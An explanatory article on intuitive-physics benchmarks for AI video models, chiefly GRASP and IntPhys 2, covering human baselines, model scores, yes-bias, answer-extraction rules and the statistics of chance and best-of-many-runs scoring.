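Jassim and colleagues gave people only the Level 2 videos because they considered Level 1 trivial for humans. They recruited 120 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged whether each of 16 videos, one per test and shown in random order, was plausible. Three people judged each video, and the majority answer counted. The trial covered 40 videos per test, or 640 of the 4,096.

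The majority answers were right about 80% of the time, which shows that the tests are solvable but probably overstates how well individual participants did. If each person is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which reaches 80% when *p* is about 71%. People tend to get the same difficult videos wrong, so voting helps less than this in practice, and a typical participant was probably right between 71% and 80% of the time.

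In one inertia test, many participants did not notice that the ball came off the wall at the wrong angle. Jassim and colleagues said they would flag the test so that other researchers could leave it out. Doing so would change the human score only a little, because even if people had been guessing on that test, they would have averaged just 82% on the other fifteen. The overall human score of 80% is a modest target, well short of the near-perfect scores one might expect for events that supposedly surprise babies. The score may be low partly because paid online participants are often in a hurry and some of the events are subtle.

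### The objection that the videos look unfamiliar

Jassim and colleagues think the 2023 models may have failed because Unity scenes look unlike their training footage. If so, GRASP partly measures how well a model handles unfamiliar-looking video.

The videos' unfamiliar look can't fully explain these models' poor scores. They named the colour of a Unity ball 70% to 93% of the time, and Video-LLaMA stayed close to chance when it was given text descriptions of the events instead of video. The artificial look may still have made motion harder to follow, since the colour scores don't rule that out. It evidently doesn't defeat every kind of model, because V-JEPA, which trains only on natural videos and has no language, picked the implausible video in a GRASP pair 66% of the time in tests by Garrido and colleagues.

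A second kind of unfamiliarity, that of the events themselves, would remain even with real footage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysMRV* that training videos overwhelmingly show events that obey physics, and argue that models therefore lean towards judging any video plausible. One model they tested, LLaVA-OneVision-2, classified most events as plausible regardless of the video. Filming GRASP's set-ups with real balls and walls would make them look familiar, but a ball beyond a solid wall would be as rare in the training data as before. This is hardly a flaw in the test, since infants haven't seen balls pass through walls either, and the method depends on that.

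### Larger models and a third level

Jassim and colleagues thought that greater size alone might bring out the missing abilities, because video models in 2023 were at least ten times smaller than the largest text models, and GPT-4 did much better than Video-LLaMA on the written descriptions.

*Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025), co-written by two of GRASP's designers, tested this hope on models with 72 and 78 billion parameters. The best model reached 99.7% on four of the Level 1 tests, but none got beyond about 54% on Level 2, which is the pattern GRASP's two levels were built to detect. The 99.7% came from one method of reading off the model's answer, and the same model got 80% to 84% with two others. The few points above chance on Level 2 may not be spread across the principles. One large model scored 97.7% on the support test, and a model that did so while guessing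 on the other fifteen tests would average 53%.

Newer models have not done much better so far. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported Level 2 scores for four recent open models, including Qwen3-VL and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The models scored between 48.4% and 50.0% when asked directly. Giving them descriptions of the scene and similar past examples raised the best score to 58.0%. Neither study covers the leading commercial models of 2026, so their performance on GRASP is an open question. Both studies also sampled one frame per second, ten per video, so the frames capture little of a quick bounce.

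The other plan was a later level in which a model would have to solve problems inside a simulated environment. A model could no longer score 50% by always answering "yes", and it would have to use its expectations about objects to complete a task. Garrido and colleagues suggest another reason for such a level, since a system may need to act on objects before it can learn how they interact. But acting also takes planning and control, and two-year-olds who search in the wrong place for a fallen ball may fail for that reason alone. An interactive level would need its own Level 1 to check that a model can push a ball as intended before testing whether it can predict where the ball will go.

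## IntPhys 2, which tests objects that leave view in realistic scenes

By 2025, the original IntPhys benchmark had become too easy for the best predictive video models. One version of V-JEPA picked out the implausible video in 98.3% of the pairs. Bordes and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research lab, also thought the benchmark's scenes were too simple. They suspected that the plain wall that rose to hide objects looked artificial enough to lower people's scores. They released a successor, IntPhys 2, in June 2025.

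V-JEPA's 98.3% on IntPhys may overstate what it had learned. In the flipped-video test from *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, V-JEPA registered surprise at upside-down and time-reversed GRASP videos but not at mirror images, as a model that expects objects to fall should. On IntPhys videos, the pattern was the opposite. A model can apparently score almost perfectly on IntPhys without a firm grasp of gravity.

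Vision-language models were still doing poorly on the original IntPhys when IntPhys 2 introduced a harder test for another family of models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56% on the original, barely better than guessing.

### One ball, one brick, four videos

Like the original benchmark, IntPhys 2 groups its videos into quadruplets. In Bordes and colleagues' main example, a silver ball rolls down a path. A brick blocks the path in two of the videos, and the path is clear in the other two. In each pair, the ball changes course in one video and continues straight in the other.

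| | The ball changes course | The ball carries straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible: the ball hit the brick | Impossible: the ball went through the brick |
| Clear path | Impossible: nothing turned the ball aside | Possible: nothing was in the way |

A viewer needs to notice both the brick and the ball's path to judge whether a video is possible. Someone who notices only the brick has to guess, because one of the two brick videos is possible and the other is not. The same is true of someone who notices only the ball's path.

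To rate the possible videos higher overall, a model has to connect the brick with the bend. Suppose it instead judges them separately, giving every video a plausibility score that starts at *c*, changes by *a* if there is a brick and changes by *b* if the ball changes course. The possible videos, one with neither feature and one with both, total *c* + (*c* + *a* + *b*). The impossible ones, with one feature each, total (*c* + *a*) + (*c* + *b*). Both totals equal 2*c* + *a* + *b*, so the model doesn't favor the possible videos.

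In IntPhys 2, each path is physically possible in one setting and impossible in the other. This is a tighter control than GRASP's, where a surface feature such as the height of a screen can correlate with the answer.

The control is weaker when a model judges the four videos one at a time. A rule that uses both cues but no physics, rejecting every video with a brick or a bend in it, gets three of the four right. It wrongly rejects only the ball that bounces off the brick. A score of 75% on single videos could therefore come from this shortcut, but consistently getting all four videos of a scene right could not. No model has come near 75% overall, so the worry is hypothetical so far.

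### Ways of losing sight of an object

Unlike some of GRASP's tests, every IntPhys 2 scene puts something out of view for part of the video. Bordes and colleagues built their scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine known for realistic lighting, and designed several kinds of task by hand:

- **Box.** The camera looks into an empty container, moves away and comes back when there is an object in it. In the plausible versions the object keeps its shape and texture, and in the implausible ones it doesn't.
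- **Barrier.** The camera goes behind a barrier and returns to where it started.
- **Cup.** The camera stays still while a rotating cup hides the object.
- **Balloon.** The camera stays still while a hot-air balloon moves vertically and blocks the view. In similar scenes, a sheet of fabric rises instead.
- **Slope.** A ball rolls downhill and changes course if it meets a solid obstacle.
- **Rail.** A ball runs along a rail, which fixes its route, and occluders hide part of the journey.
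- **Movable boxes.** A box blocks a rolling ball or changes how much an occluder hides.

The main set has 240 videos each for permanence, immutability and continuity, and all three use the same eight set-ups in the same numbers. Solidity has its own set-ups and 292 videos. Scenery and camera movements match between the permanence and immutability videos, so their scores are easier to compare with each other than with solidity scores.

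The moving camera makes the task harder. If only a ball moves, any change on the screen is probably the ball, but a moving camera changes nearly everything on the screen, so the viewer has to separate the camera's movement from the objects'. Looking away and back is also a more natural way to lose sight of something than having a wall rise in front of it. Fixed-camera scenes make up about two-fifths of the main set.

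Objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier benchmarks, which strains the memory of predictive video models. V-JEPA did best when it handled 16 frames at a time at six frames per second, which is less than three seconds of video in clips that last about ten. If an object is hidden for longer than that, the model's input no longer includes the frames that showed it by the time it reappears. Bordes and colleagues say that this makes most of the videos impossible to judge. V-JEPA 2, a later model, did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds, and scored only about four points higher. Longer input may help, but the models evidently have other weaknesses too.

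Vision-language models receive frames from both the beginning and the end of a video, so their problem is more likely to be the gaps between sampled frames.

The realistic rendering adds shadows, changing light and cluttered backgrounds. Settings include salt flats, a race track, a tropical island, a parking garage, a prison cell and a restaurant. The hardest scenes use objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units, and leaves sometimes move in front of the camera. Unlike GRASP's questions, the prompts don't indicate where to look. One asks only whether "the behavior of the objects" is plausible, so a model must first find the relevant object.

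Low scores on IntPhys 2 are harder to interpret because it has nothing like GRASP's Level 1. For example, Bordes and colleagues examined how Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, stored frames. In one simple test scene, the ball disappeared from the model's reconstruction after a few frames, although it was still visible in the video. They guess that the ball was too small for the model's compression to preserve. If a model loses a visible ball, we can't tell from its score whether it expects a hidden ball to continue existing.

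### Debug, main and held-out sets

The benchmark has 1,416 videos in three sets.

| Set | Scenes | Videos | Camera | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | Fixed | Checking settings and consistency |
| Main | 253 | 1,012 | Fixed and moving | Comparing models |
| Held-out | 86 | 344 | Moving | Final test, with private answers |

The debug set has five scenes with bright, easily visible objects. The team recorded each scene's four videos three times, for a total of 60 videos. The three recordings look the same to a person but differ in tiny ways, such as the shape of a passing cloud. A model that understands the scene should give the same answer for all three.

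The main set has three difficulty levels. Easy scenes show plain, colourful shapes on a tiled floor under an open sky. Medium scenes use textured shapes in more varied places, and hard scenes use realistic objects and busy backgrounds. The levels differ greatly in size. Judging from the published percentages, the easy level has only about 100 videos, so a few lucky answers can shift its score by several points.

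The held-out set resembles the hard level. Meta releases the videos but keeps the correct answers private, so researchers have to submit their model's answers to Meta FAIR's leaderboard to get a score. The correct answers to the main set are public, so a model that did well on the main set but badly on the held-out set might have been trained on those answers.

The benchmark is deliberately small. Rendering it took about an hour on a group of graphics processors, and the team could easily have produced many thousands more videos, but most would have been near-copies and would have given developers more material to train on. The small size makes scores less statistically precise, especially those for a single principle.

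### How people judged the videos

Each of the 1,416 videos was rated by three annotators, recruited through a company called Moravia, on a scale from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). No annotator rated more than 96 videos. Before starting, each annotator watched ten plausible videos and was told only that the objects in them behaved normally, which resembles the familiarisation phase in infant experiments.

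The annotators' majority vote was correct for 96.44% of the main set and 92.44% of the held-out set. As with GRASP, these figures probably overstate individual accuracy. A typical annotator was probably right 89% to 96% of the time on the main set and 83% to 92% of the time on the held-out set.

These scores are well above the 80% that people got on GRASP. The familiarisation may have helped. Each annotator also saw all four videos of a scene, though in random order and mixed with other scenes, and someone who remembers the ball bouncing off a brick may find it easier to notice when the ball later rolls through one. The vision-language models judged each video without having seen the others.

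More realistic scenes made little difference to people, who scored 96.17% on the easy level, 97.8% on the medium level and 95.5% on the hard level. Since people can judge the videos reliably, ambiguity does not explain a model's failures on them.

### Model scores in 2025

Bordes and colleagues tested four vision-language models and four predictive video models. The vision-language models had to say whether a single video was plausible. The predictive models have no language, so the researchers measured which video in a matched pair gave a higher surprise score. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both cases.

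| Model | Task | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Single videos | not reported | 96.44 | 92.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single videos | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| GPT-4o | Single videos | not reported | 53.75 | 53.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single videos | 55.81 | 52.27 | 52.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | Single videos | not reported | 52.27 | 49.12 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Pairs | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
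| V-JEPA | Pairs | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pairs | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Cosmos-4B | Pairs | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |

The held-out scores are more trustworthy than the main-set scores because each model got only one run on the held-out set. On the main set, the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different prompts, frame counts and other settings, and reported the best result for each column. Picking the best result raises scores, even for a model that is only guessing. It also explains why GPT-4o's scores on the three difficulty levels (57.69%, 54.75% and 54.17%) are all higher than its score on the whole set, which would be impossible if they came from the same run.

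A model that guesses on 344 videos will score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of cases. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 VL all fall in that range. Gemini 2.5 Flash is just outside it, so it may have a slight ability to do the task. Its best result was 64.42% on the easy level, and its score fell to 56.75% on the medium level and 54.46% on the hard level. A weak ability that fails in cluttered scenes would produce this pattern, but the easy level is small and 64.42% is the best of many attempts.

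V-JEPA 2's score of 56.40% is slightly higher than Gemini's but is weaker evidence. The 344 held-out videos make only 172 pairs, so guessing can easily produce 56%. Comparing two matched videos is also easier than judging one, because the pair shares its scenery and camera movement and any difference in surprise should come from the event. When the researchers had the predictive models classify single videos, as people do, accuracy moved closer to chance.

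The predictive models' scores fell the most from IntPhys to IntPhys 2, with V-JEPA dropping from 98% to 54% and Cosmos from 85% to chance. Bordes and colleagues mention memory as one likely cause. To check whether their new way of measuring surprise caused the drop, they also tested V-JEPA with the earlier method, and it scored about the same (52.96%). The two Gemini models were already close to chance on the simple scenes in IntPhys and scored within a few points of that on IntPhys 2, so harder scenes can't be the main reason they fail.

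### Scores by principle and camera

The breakdown by principle is most likely to show any specific ability that the low averages obscure. Each cell gives the best score, as a percentage, from several runs on that part of the main set.

| Principle and camera | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 VL | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, fixed | 100.0 | 64.42 | 59.62 | 53.85 | 59.62 |
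| Permanence, moving | 99.26 | 58.82 | 58.82 | 54.41 | 57.35 |
| Immutability, fixed | 97.11 | 59.62 | 58.65 | 56.73 | 55.77 |
| Immutability, moving | 90.44 | 63.97 | 59.56 | 53.68 | 58.72 |
| Continuity, fixed | 99.04 | 54.81 | 54.81 | 52.88 | 57.69 |
| Continuity, moving | 94.44 | 55.15 | 57.35 | 54.41 | 75.00 |
| Solidity, fixed | 96.15 | 55.77 | 56.73 | 50.96 | 46.15 |
| Solidity, moving | 95.21 | 56.38 | 55.32 | 51.06 | 58.51 |

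People do slightly better on all four principles when the camera is still. Their weakest result, 90.44%, is for immutability with a moving camera. This makes sense because an object that looks a little different after the camera moves may have changed or may just be seen from a new angle.

The vision-language models show no such pattern. With a fixed camera, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on permanence and worse on immutability, while the other models' scores mostly differed by a few points in either direction. Bordes and colleagues consider permanence the easiest principle for both people and models, since the objects in those scenes don't move by themselves. GPT-4o does slightly better on permanence than on the other principles, and Qwen 2.5 VL does no better.

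V-JEPA 2 scored 75% on continuity with a moving camera, picking the right video in 51 of 68 pairs. Guessing would almost never do this well, even with several attempts. With a fixed camera, however, the model scored only 57.69% on continuity and below chance on solidity. A general expectation that objects move along connected paths should not depend on whether the camera moves. The set-ups for the two camera types differ somewhat, so the model may have responded to something particular to the moving-camera scenes. Bordes and colleagues warn against reading much into results on such small subsets.

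Some of the other predictive models also had isolated high scores. V-JEPA scored 67.65% on permanence with a moving camera, where Cosmos scored 41.18%, and VideoMAEv2 scored 65.38% on continuity with a fixed camera. With this many conditions and few test items in each, some scores will be high or low by chance, so a convincing result would have to recur in new scenes.

### Newer models

Further IntPhys 2 results published in 2026 all use the main set. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open vision-language models and reported separate scores for possible and impossible videos. Wang and colleagues, whose GRASP results appear above, tested four newer open models. In *PhiZero*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, which forecasts events in a compressed code learned from video.

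| Model | Tested by | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Zhao and colleagues | Single videos | 50.20 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Zhao and colleagues | Single videos | 49.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | Wang and colleagues | Single videos | 49.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | Wang and colleagues | Single videos | 50.10 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Wang and colleagues | Single videos | 49.90 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | Wang and colleagues | Single videos | 48.02 |
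| PhiZero | Shang and colleagues | Pairs | 56.34 |

All six vision-language models scored at chance. Qwen3-VL scored lower than the 52.27% reported for its predecessor, Qwen 2.5 VL, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Bordes and colleagues reported the best of many runs, while the results here come from a single set-up. With the scene descriptions and examples that Wang and colleagues also used on GRASP, Qwen3-VL's score rose to 53.95%, while LLaVA-OneVision-2 reached 50.20%.

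Zhao and colleagues report that InternVL2.5 got 93.48% of the possible videos right but only 6.92% of the impossible ones. It therefore judged about 93% of the videos in each group possible, and whether a ball obeyed physics made practically no difference to its answer. VideoLLaMA3 judged 80% of the possible videos and 82% of the impossible ones possible. Asking the models to describe what they saw before giving a verdict hardly changed their overall scores, which moved to 49.11% and 49.80%.

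PhiZero did better, but under easier conditions. Shang and colleagues had the model compute how likely each of the two videos in a pair was and counted the likelier one as its answer. PhiZero's 56.34% is the top score in their table, which also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but those models judged one video at a time. The table leaves out V-JEPA 2, which scored 57.51% in the 2025 tests. PhiZero scored about 61% on the easy and medium levels and 52.38% on the hard level, so a method that works on textured balls and cubes in varied places may fail on suitcases and crowded backgrounds.

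These 2026 studies cover open models and one research system. They include no scores for Gemini 3 or 4, GPT-5 or 6, or any version of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 56% dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how those models would do. Testing each of them once on the 344 held-out videos would be more informative than a high score on the main set, because the main set's answers have been public since June 2025.

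## How yes-or-no answers are scored and what chance looks like

To produce a result such as "Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56%", an evaluator picks the frames, writes a prompt, gets an answer from the model, converts it to "yes" or "no" and counts the correct ones. Each step can change the score by a few points, and models often score only a few points above chance on these benchmarks.

### From video to verdict

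The Gemini models accept whole video files, but Google's software keeps only one frame per second, so a ten-second IntPhys 2 video becomes ten frames. For models that don't accept video files, Bordes and colleagues chose evenly spaced frames. To give Gemini more frames, they had to make the videos longer. Giving it 120 frames meant stretching a ten-second video to two minutes, so a ball that should land after one second takes twelve. They told the model in the prompts to ignore playback speed, but it could still reasonably label such a slow fall implausible.

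Bordes and colleagues wrote a short prompt and a detailed one. The short prompt asks whether the objects' behaviour is plausible and lets the model reason in writing before it finishes with "Yes" or "No". The detailed prompt asks whether the behaviour fits Earth's physical laws and forbids any text besides the answer, so the model can't reason in writing first. It has two versions, one for "yes" or "no" and one for 1 or 0.

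The experimenter can let the model write freely, or compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If a model puts 60% on "yes" and 40% on "no", the comparison always gives "yes". When a model writes freely, software usually draws each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. At a temperature of 0.6, which Ballout and colleagues used, this model would say "no" about a third of the time.

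GRASP scores can vary widely with the method used to get a model's answer. On Level 1, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL named the direction of a rolling ball correctly 52.5% of the time when it wrote freely, 99.4% when its answer was chosen by comparing probabilities, and 41.7% when it described the video first. The videos were the same each time, so most of this difference can't come from what the model saw. No method was best everywhere. The largest InternVL 2.5 scored 89.1% on shape when its answers were chosen by comparing probabilities and 100% when it described the video first.

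Scoring free-text answers also requires extracting a verdict. If a model writes, "Yes, the ball reaches the brick, but it goes straight through, so no," Wang and colleagues would score it as "yes" on GRASP because they take the first valid "yes" or "no". Zhao and colleagues, who take the final one on IntPhys 2, would score it as "no". They also count unusable answers as wrong and cap direct answers at 32 tokens (pieces of words), so a model that explains its answer first may be cut off before giving a verdict. Some 2023 models scored below 50% on GRASP because its original rule accepted only answers that began with "yes" or "no".

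### What a guesser scores

Half of the videos in IntPhys 2's main set are possible and half are impossible. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50%, and a model that flips a coin also scores 50% on average. The two models get different scores when credit requires several correct answers at once.

| What counts as one correct item | Always "yes" | Coin flips | "Yes" 93% of the time |
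|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A pair, both videos right | 0% | 25% | 6.5% |
| A quadruplet, all four right | 0% | 6.25% | 0.4% |

The pair figures follow the same *p*(1 − *p*) formula as Minimal Video Pairs, where *p* is the probability of answering "yes". The formula is squared for a quadruplet, so no fixed value of *p* scores higher than a fair coin flip there either.

"Pair accuracy" can also mean how often a predictive video model picks the less plausible of two videos, which guessing would get right half the time. A pair score of 40% is below chance on this measure, but well above chance if the model must judge both videos correctly.

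*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* uses a scene-level score as its main measure on IntPhys 2, and notes that a model can classify most videos correctly and still fail if it doesn't rank them consistently within a scene. The chance level for a scene-level score depends on the scoring rule. If both possible videos must rank above both impossible ones, a random ranking succeeds one time in six. If only the total scores of the two pairs have to be in the right order, it succeeds half the time.

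Publishing single-video and pair accuracy together lets readers calculate how often a model gives the same answer to both videos in a pair, which neither score reveals alone. When the two videos have opposite correct answers, a model that answers both the same way gets exactly one right. If its single-video accuracy is *a* and its pair accuracy is *b*, the fraction of such pairs where it gave the same answer twice is 2(*a* − *b*). For a model that guesses at random, that is 2(50% − 25%), or half.

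The method in *PhysMind* (2026) scored 59.64% on single videos and 27.09% on pairs in Physion++, a benchmark that asks whether objects will touch. It therefore gave the same answer to both videos in about 65% of the pairs, more often than a coin would. Despite scoring nearly 60% on single videos, the model was often not telling the two situations apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) got 22.40% of the pairs right, compared with 22.92% for the study's random guesser.

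### Separating yes-bias from ability

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the video shows. Let *h* be the share of possible videos that a model calls possible, and *f* the share of impossible videos that it also calls possible. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds:

(*h* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = 50% + (*h* − *f*) / 2

The class gap, |*h* − (1 − *f*)|, is the difference between a model's accuracy on possible videos and its accuracy on impossible ones. It grows when the model leans towards one answer, whereas balanced accuracy rises when the model responds differently to the two kinds of video.

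Balanced accuracy is useful when one kind of video is more common. If 90 of 100 videos are possible, a model that always says "yes" has a plain accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. IntPhys 2's main set has 506 videos of each kind, so plain and balanced accuracy are the same. Balanced accuracy can't reveal a bias toward one answer there, so readers need the class gap, which is the difference between accuracy on possible videos and accuracy on impossible ones.

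InternVL2.5-8B shows why accuracy and the class gap are both useful. It called about 93% of the possible videos possible, and about 93% of the impossible ones too, which gave it a class gap of 86.56 points. When Zhao and colleagues asked it to describe and explain the events before giving a verdict, the gap fell to 72.92 points but accuracy stayed at chance, because the model answered "impossible" more often without getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

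The model showed a little ability on PriorPair, the same researchers' own benchmark. PriorPair matches videos of expected events with edited or generated versions in which physics breaks or the expected event fails to happen. InternVL2.5-8B got 98.81% of the expected videos right and 13.10% of the others. Its average, 55.95%, is a little above chance, but it got both videos right in only 13.10% of pairs, about half the 25% expected from random guessing. A strong lean towards "yes" can hide a small ability, because a model may answer "yes" to both videos even if it gives "yes" a slightly lower probability for the impossible one. Comparing the two probabilities would reveal that difference.

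The rarity of impossible events in training videos can't fully explain this lean toward "yes", because it also appears on questions unrelated to physics. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used six sets of paired yes-or-no questions about still images. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three of the sets, although "yes" was correct only about half the time.

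The researchers traced part of the bias to attention, which is how a model weighs the parts of its input. In its last layers, LLaVA-1.5 put a lot of attention on the standard text that comes before every image. Redirecting that attention to the image and the question reduced the bias, and on one set the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled. Redirecting all of it to the question helped more than redirecting all of it to the image. If the same holds for video, telling a model to pay more attention to what it is shown may not be the best way to reduce the bias.

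Prompts also shift a model's bias toward one answer. *PhyDetEx* (2025), which tested how well models detect implausible events in AI-generated videos, compared several prompts. Nearly all the vision-language models became substantially more accurate on implausible videos with some of the prompts, but less accurate on plausible ones. A paper that reports only accuracy on implausible videos could present this as progress.

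### How settings changed the answers on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues varied one setting at a time to see how much the scores changed. They kept the temperature at 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

The prompt mattered a great deal, and the best one sometimes differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with "yes" or "no" than with 1 or 0, and Qwen 2.5 VL couldn't follow the 1-or-0 instruction properly. Wang and colleagues later used the 1-or-0 version for all their models, noting that the official code contains several variants of the prompt and the parsing. Qwen3-VL's 49.90% may therefore be partly due to the answer format, although a newer model may handle that format better.

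Bordes and colleagues also gave the models 10, 30, 60 or 120 frames. Most did worse with more frames, which the researchers interpret as difficulty with long inputs. This is evidence against the idea that models fail mainly because the crucial moment falls between two frames, since extra frames should then have helped. It doesn't rule the idea out, at least for Gemini, because its extra frames came with slower motion.

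Some models gave different answers to the same prompt and video even at a temperature of 0, so the researchers ran each prompt at least twice. On the debug set, they counted a model as correct only if it got all three near-identical renderings of a video right. They found that models can be very sensitive to differences people don't notice, such as compression noise.

The chance level on this debug test depends on how a model guesses. A model that guesses separately for each rendering gets all three right 12.5% of the time, while one that guesses once and repeats its answer gets 50%. A low score can therefore mean unstable answers, wrong answers or both. The 60 videos form only 20 groups of three, so luck alone can easily shift a score by ten points.

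We would expect this instability from models that are close to guessing. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a different cloud can change the answer.

### Sampling error and the best of a dozen runs

A model that guesses yes or no with equal probability rarely scores exactly 50%. The typical difference from 50%, called the standard error, is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of videos.

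| Part of IntPhys 2 | Videos | Standard error of a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 1,012 | 1.6 points |
| Held-out set | 344 | 2.7 points |
| Easy level of the main set | about 104 (inferred from the scores) | 4.9 points |

Comparing two models is even less precise, because both scores vary. On the held-out set, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 2.9 points ahead of GPT-4o, but the standard error of that gap is about 3.8 points if their errors are unrelated. A reanalysis in *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in a public comparison of language models were not statistically significant. With more test items, small differences become meaningful. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the best score on Minimal Video Pairs, 40.2%, as close to the 25% expected from guessing. But even the leaderboard's reduced version of that benchmark has about 2,500 pairs, so the standard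 error is less than one point and luck can't explain the 15-point gap.

Each main-set score is the best of about a dozen runs, so even a model that only guessed would be expected to score above 50%. The best of 12 independent results averages about 1.63 standard errors above the mean, which would give a guesser an average best score of about 52.6% on the main set and 58% on the easy level. In an appendix on the predictive models, Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that taking a maximum raises noisy scores. Ballout and colleagues averaged three runs when they let models write freely, and the largest open models they tested reached at most 52% on IntPhys 2.

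These estimates assume a dozen independent runs, but the real runs weren't independent, because repeating a prompt at a temperature of 0 gives mostly the same answers. If the dozen runs were equivalent to only three independent ones, the average best score for a guesser would drop to about 51.3% on the main set and 54% on the easy level.

A model that gives the same answer to all four matched videos of a scene, perhaps because they look so alike, always gets exactly two right. If it does this for every scene, it scores 50% every time it is run. Three of the four open models that Wang and colleagues tested on the main set got 505, 507 and 505 videos right out of 1,012. Random guessing would give a score within one video of half only about one time in 13, so these models were probably giving matched videos the same answer.

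Matching can also make scores noisier. If a model got every scene either entirely right or entirely wrong, the main set's 1,012 questions would give only as much information as 253 independent ones, and the standard error would double to 3.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for grouping can more than triple the standard error, based on two popular tests with grouped questions. Anyone with the individual answers can check whether matching makes the scores more or less noisy.

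Gemini 2.5 Flash's 64.42% on the easy scenes, or 67 correct answers out of 104, looks less impressive given how well repeated guessing can score. A coin-flipper scores at least that high in about one run in 450, and has about a one in 40 chance of doing so at least once in a dozen independent runs. IntPhys 2 tested four vision-language models, and the chance that at least one of four guessers would reach that score in a dozen runs each is about one in ten. GPT-4o's 57.69% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 58.65% on the same scenes are about what the best of a dozen guessing runs would produce.

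The lower score of 55.63% on the whole main set is better evidence, because random guessing would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching it in a dozen runs. The held-out score of 56.10% also came from a single run. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably had a real advantage over guessing in 2025, but of about five or six points rather than fourteen.

### How people and models are compared

People and models did not take the same test on IntPhys 2.

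| | People | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Ten plausible videos | No videos, but more detailed instructions |
| Input | The whole video | Selected frames |
| Other videos from the same scene | Seen, in random order | Not seen |
| Answer | A rating from 1 to 4 | "Yes" or "no", or 1 or 0 |
| Final score | Majority vote of three people | Best of about a dozen runs (one run on the held-out set) |

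The familiarisation videos and the chance to compare the four videos of a scene both help a person decide how odd an event has to look before it counts as implausible. A model with a strong yes-bias gets this threshold wrong.

Bordes and colleagues left out the familiarisation. They wrote that the models of the time couldn't process ten videos at once and didn't learn from earlier context. The first reason is doubtful, at least for Gemini, because ten videos at one frame per second make 100 frames, and the researchers gave models as many as 120. Showing a model the ten plausible videos before each question would have more closely matched what people got, and might have reduced the yes-bias or made it worse.

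Bordes and colleagues chose the best run to compensate models for their limited memory, but this isn't equivalent to a majority vote. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, while a majority vote removes some careless mistakes without them. A majority vote over three of a model's runs would be a closer equivalent. It would help only if the model's mistakes varied from run to run, so it wouldn't help a model that always says "yes".

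Some of these differences widen the gap and others narrow it, but none is large enough to explain it. Without the vote, a typical annotator was probably right on at least 83% of the held-out videos, which is still 27 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best vision-language model that Bordes and colleagues tested. People would probably lose some of that lead if they had to judge ten still frames without familiarisation. That test would show how much of the lead comes from knowing how objects behave.

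## Measuring surprise in models that predict video

A predictive video model has no language, so researchers cannot ask it whether a ball should have come out from behind a screen. Instead, they give it the start of a video, let it predict what comes next, and measure how far the prediction is from what the video then shows. They call this gap surprise. If the model has learned how objects behave, the gap should be larger when the ball fails to come out than when it rolls into view. The method closely resembles measuring how long babies look at an event to infer what they expect.

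### The sliding window

V-JEPA and similar models can take in only a few seconds of video at a time, so Garrido and colleagues slide a short window along the video. In each window, the model receives the first few frames, called the context, and forecasts the rest. The surprise for a window that starts at frame *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = ‖ *p*(*f*(*V*(*t* : *t*+*C*))) − *g*(*V*(*t* : *t*+*C*+*M*)) ‖₁

- *V* is the video, and the colon marks a stretch of frames, so *V*(*t* : *t*+*C*) is the context.
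- *C* is the number of context frames, and *M* is the number of frames to forecast. The whole window is *C* + *M* frames long, usually 16.
- *f* is the context encoder, a neural network that turns the context into lists of numbers (vectors).
- *p* is the predictor, a second network that turns those vectors into a forecast for the next *M* frames.
- *g* is the target encoder. It processes the whole window, and the researchers keep only its vectors for the last *M* frames. In V-JEPA, it is a slowly updated copy of *f*.
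- ‖ ‖₁ is the distance between forecast and outcome, which adds up the absolute differences between their numbers.

The window then moves forward by a fixed number of frames, the stride, which Garrido and colleagues set to two. This gives a series of surprise values for the video. Average surprise is the mean of the series, and maximum surprise is its largest value.

### Pixels or internal features

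The formula also works for models that predict pixels. VideoMAEv2 was trained to fill in missing patches of video, so *g* only rescales the real pixels, and the surprise is the difference between the predicted pixels and the rescaled real ones. V-JEPA instead predicts its own internal features.

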